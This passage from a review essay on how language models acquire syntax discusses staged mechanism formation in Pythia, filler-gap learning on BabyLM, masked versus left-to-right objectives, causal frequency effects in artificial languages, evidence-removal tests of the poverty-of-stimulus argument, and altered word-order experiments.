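The other task uses openings like "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", which should be followed by a full stop. If "that" replaces "who", the next word should be one like "him". At step 2,000, swaps worked at "who", at the "the" after it and at the last word. Swaps at the main verb worked only after step 10,000. In both tasks, the model first learned to move information directly from the word that differs to the end of the opening, and later learned to pass it through words in between. Arora and colleagues conclude that such mechanisms develop in discrete stages rather than gradually.

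The locations of the effects are better evidence than their sizes. DAS found effects at every checkpoint, even before training began, because its search can create some of the effect it measures. But linear probes, which are trained without using the model's output, mostly found the same locations.

It is less certain that the stages are discrete. Pythia was trained on about two million tokens per step, so a change that looks sudden between steps 1,000 and 2,000 could have built up gradually across two billion tokens. The stages might also differ if the training text were in a different order.

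### Filler-gap learning on child-scale text

Two billion tokens is far more language than a child hears. *Filling in the Mechanisms*, published in April 2026, therefore studied a model trained on the BabyLM corpus, about 100 million words meant to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. The model has the same design as GPT-2 small. The main analysis used 19 checkpoints between 1 million and 100 million tokens, all from the first of the model's ten passes through the corpus.

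The researchers used DAS on two constructions. Wh-questions such as "What did the doctor do" are common in speech to children, while topicalisation, as in "Actually, the book the author read", is almost absent from it. They learned a direction from 2,000 pairs at each of six positions in each of the 12 layers, repeated this at least six times, and reported the log odds-ratio in the best layer.

For wh-questions, the effect grew from about 0.8 at 1 million tokens to about 3 at 10 million, and passed 8 after about 50 million. These are the averages at 100 million:

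| Direction learned from | Tested on wh-questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Wh-questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions worked best on the construction they came from, but they also transferred to the other one. Transfer was stronger from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Their text contradicts one of their figure captions about whether this difference lasts beyond 100 million tokens.

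They conclude that next-word prediction alone is not enough to learn filler-gap dependencies from the amount of language a human receives. Children show some sensitivity to these dependencies at 18 months, but the model's effect was still weak at 10 million tokens, which corresponds to the input of a child aged two to five.

The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Nobody knows what log odds-ratio would correspond to an infant's behaviour in an experiment. The study calls effects above 8 strong based on CausalGym's scores for Pythia, but those scores are averages over all layers, which are lower than the score in the best layer.

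The experiment also had no control task, so part of the growth may reflect how easily DAS can steer a better-trained model. In CausalGym, the raw DAS score similarly rose with model size, from 3.94 in the smallest Pythia model to 9.95 in the largest, but only from 1.84 to 2.48 after Arora and colleagues subtracted the control score. Because the checkpoints differ only in the amount of training, comparing them can't show whether another objective would have produced the mechanism sooner.

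### Masked or left-to-right training

Graichen and colleagues compared masked and left-to-right models using 134 average BLiMP scores from published studies. They found that left-to-right models scored about nine points lower, after correcting for the amount of training text.

That correction is weak for small models. It assumes that every additional billion tokens adds the same 0.002 points, although Graichen and colleagues themselves observe that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text. It therefore barely adjusts for the difference between 10 million words and a billion. The analysis also leaves out the number of parameters.

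Bazin and colleagues found the same pattern among models trained on at most 100 million words:

| Model | Objective | Words of training text | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Left-to-right | 100 million | 75% |
| MiniBERTa | Masked | 10 million | 73% |
| ELC-BERT | Masked | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | Both | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | Both | 100 million | 86% |

These models differ in much more than their objectives. ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT won rounds of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train good models on little text, whereas GPT-2 was one of the organisers' baselines. ELC-BERT also connects its layers in an unusual way, and two thirds of GPT-BERT's training text came from outside the BabyLM corpus.

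Graichen and colleagues argue that a masked model's access to later words can't fully explain its advantage, since BLiMP compares whole sentences. They suggest that masked training produces better representations of sentences. But masked models are also scored differently. The usual score can count one error twice, which may widen the gap between a good sentence and a bad one, so some of the nine-point advantage could come from the scoring.

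Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair comparison in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* by training a masked model (LTG-BERT) and a left-to-right model (GPT-2) on identical text, with 12 passes each. But the two models still have different architectures, and the statistical tests pool their results.

GPT-BERT predicts a hidden word from the position just before that word, as a left-to-right model does, so the same network can train on either masked or left-to-right prediction. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by training it once with each objective on the same text and scoring both versions in the same way.

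Even that would not settle what happens in large models. In the studies Graichen and colleagues reviewed, all the BLiMP scores for models with more than a billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training text came from left-to-right models.

### Frequency and what comes with it

The training text is easier to change than the objective, but it is hard to change only one thing about it. The simplest approach is to leave the text as it is and compare how often constructions occur with how well a model handles them. Boguraev and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that directions from common constructions tended to work more widely. But common constructions may also be shorter or simpler, which could explain the result instead.

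In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading such comparisons can be, using artificial languages generated by probabilistic finite automata. These automata move at random between a fixed number of states and produce a symbol with each move. Some moves are more likely than others, so some events are naturally rare.

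They related the frequency of an event to a model's error on it in two ways. For the correlational estimate, they generated text freely and then counted the event. For the causal estimate, they fixed the count in advance. Their program first sets how many occurrences each string will contain, then generates the string move by move, weighting each move by the chance of still reaching that number.

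If $A$ is the automaton, $n$ the count and $M$ the error, the two estimates are:

$$E[M\mid n]=\sum_A P(A\mid n)\,E[M\mid A,n]\qquad E[M\mid \text{do}(n)]=\sum_A P(A)\,E[M\mid A,n]$$

The first gives more weight to automata that naturally tend to produce $n$ occurrences. The second gives each automaton the same weight at every count. With invented errors for two kinds of automaton, the difference looks like this:

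| Occurrences | Easy automata | Hard automata | Correlational estimate | Causal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 250 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Additional examples help with both easy and hard automata. But if 90% of the freely generated texts with 10 occurrences come from easy automata, and 90% of those with 250 come from hard ones, the correlational estimate makes additional examples look harmful. The causal estimate uses half easy and half hard automata at both counts.

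The experiments produced the same reversal. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built 952 random automata with 50 states each, trained LSTMs and Transformers on their output, and fixed the number of times a chosen symbol occurred for 97 of them. In freely generated text, the error on the symbol rose with its count up to about 250 occurrences, then fell. When the researchers set the count, the error fell as the count grew. The results differed because automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn.

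The counts don't carry over to English, because the models learned from the automaton's full set of next-symbol probabilities, which is more informative than the single next word that a language model gets. Fixing the count also doesn't completely isolate its effect, because strings with fewer occurrences may be shorter too. But the experiment gives a good reason to distrust any claim about what training data a model needs if the claim rests only on natural frequencies.

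### Removing the direct evidence

A program can control how often a construction occurs in English text only if it can recognise the construction. Researchers can still remove the examples that a filter finds and train a model on the rest. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Chomsky's argument that children must have an innate bias specific to language, because they learn the right rules of grammar despite hearing too few informative sentences to rule out the wrong ones.

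Yes/no questions are the classic case. The question form of "The man who can read will leave" is "Will the man who can read leave?" A child whose rule was to move the first auxiliary instead of the main one would say "\*Can the man who read will leave?" Only sentences with an auxiliary inside the subject distinguish the two rules, and these made up about 0.2% of the sentences in the training text that Yang and colleagues compiled.

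Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 minimal pairs and covers three other phenomena besides these questions:

- Binding: "The boy said the girl likes herself" and "\*The boy said the girl likes himself"
- Islands: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" and "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" and "\*Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained models from scratch on 10, 30 or 50 million words, about three quarters of it transcribed speech. One version of the text had no direct evidence for the right rules. In a second version of the same length, they put such sentences back at their natural rate. These are the average accuracies of three GPT-2-style models in each condition:

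| Phenomenon | 10M words, removed | 10M words, included | 50M words, removed | 50M words, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 53.4% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 67.9% | 72.2% | 76.2% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 64.9% | 84.9% | 75.2% |

Removing the evidence had no consistent effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that Transformers can learn these rules partly from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that show related patterns. They note that earlier removal studies, including one by Abhinav Patil and colleagues that used BLiMP, reached similar conclusions.

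The binding results at 50 million words support this best, because the models did clearly better than chance and no worse without the direct evidence. The results for questions are weak evidence, because the models were already close to guessing and removing the direct evidence could hardly lower their accuracy. Yang and colleagues list no direct evidence for "wanna", so something else must explain the 13-point gap at 10 million words. They suggest that "wanna" became relatively more common among the remaining questions, but the sentences they put back make up only about 0.3% of the text. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since accuracy varied greatly among the three models trained with the evidence included.

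Scores above 50% are also weak evidence of a structural rule. Trained on the 10-million-word text without direct evidence, a 5-gram model scored 60.7% on questions, five points better than the Transformers, and 77.4% on "wanna", about the same as them. "Who do you wanna laugh" is five words long, so a 5-gram model can judge all of it at once. A model could also pass that pair while wrongly rejecting "Who do you want to laugh?", so the pair doesn't test whether the model distinguishes "wanna" from "want to". The Transformers had a clearer advantage on islands, scoring 68.2% against the 5-gram model's 58.3%.

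The kind of training text affected accuracy more than removing the sentences did. Models trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia scored only 25.6% on "wanna", a word that appears in about one in 9,000 sentences in the largest Wikipedia sample. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text, scored 95.1% on islands but 43.6% on "wanna". But on yes/no questions, models trained on Wikipedia were more accurate at every size, by about five to nine points.

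The models also learned less than children do from similar amounts of language. Binding accuracy reached 73.1% with 100 million words, whereas children score close to 90% by the age of six, though on a different kind of test.

Yang and colleagues also tried changing the learner while keeping the text at 10 million words. In one version, they used parse trees to guide the network's attention. This gave the best results on BLiMP and two similar benchmarks, but on PoSH-Bench the improvement was much smaller and came mainly from questions. A training signal that improves grammar in general may therefore do little for particular rare constructions. (The guided model also trained on single sentences instead of longer passages, so the guidance was not the only difference.)

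Other researchers have added examples instead of removing them. *Filling in the Mechanisms* describes two such studies. Lan and colleagues improved models' performance on parasitic gaps by adding sentences that contain them. Katherine Howitt and colleagues added clefts or topicalised sentences to the training text of LSTMs, but this didn't improve performance on other filler-gap constructions. So even when DAS finds a direction that works in several constructions, training a model on examples of one may not teach it another. The comparison is loose, though, because the DAS studies used Transformers rather than LSTMs.

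### Changing the word order

Xu and colleagues altered the word order of English and Japanese to break regularities found across languages. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, like English, usually have prepositions, while languages with the opposite order, like Japanese, usually have postpositions. In one version of English, their program changed "in the house" to "the house in" wherever it found such a phrase, and left all other word order unchanged. They used 100 million words of Wikipedia to make five altered versions of each language, each breaking one regularity, and trained models on each version and on unaltered text.

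They then showed each model pairs of sentences that differed only in this order, and counted the order used in that model's training text as correct. Every model trained on altered text chose the altered order far more often than chance. This result ties the preference to the order in the training text about as directly as possible, because the original and altered texts were meant to differ only in that order.

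The altered languages took longer to learn. Over the 12 passes, models trained on unaltered text did better on these pairs in all ten comparisons. By the end of training, only English with verbs and objects reversed was significantly harder to predict than the original. On versions of BLiMP and its Japanese counterpart with the same alterations, models trained on unaltered text were significantly better in six of ten comparisons, or four after correcting for the number of tests. Xu and colleagues take the delay as evidence that these networks learn the common combinations of word orders more easily, even though Transformers were not designed specifically for language.

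Errors in the altered text could also explain the delay. The program relies on an automatic parser, and when it reversed English verbs and objects, about a quarter of its swaps were wrong and it missed about a quarter of those it should have made. The altered text follows its own rule less consistently than real English does, which would slow down any learner. Training on ordinary English with a similar number of random misplacements would show how much of the delay comes from these errors. The statistical tests also exaggerate how certain the differences are, because they treat a model's scores after successive passes as independent.
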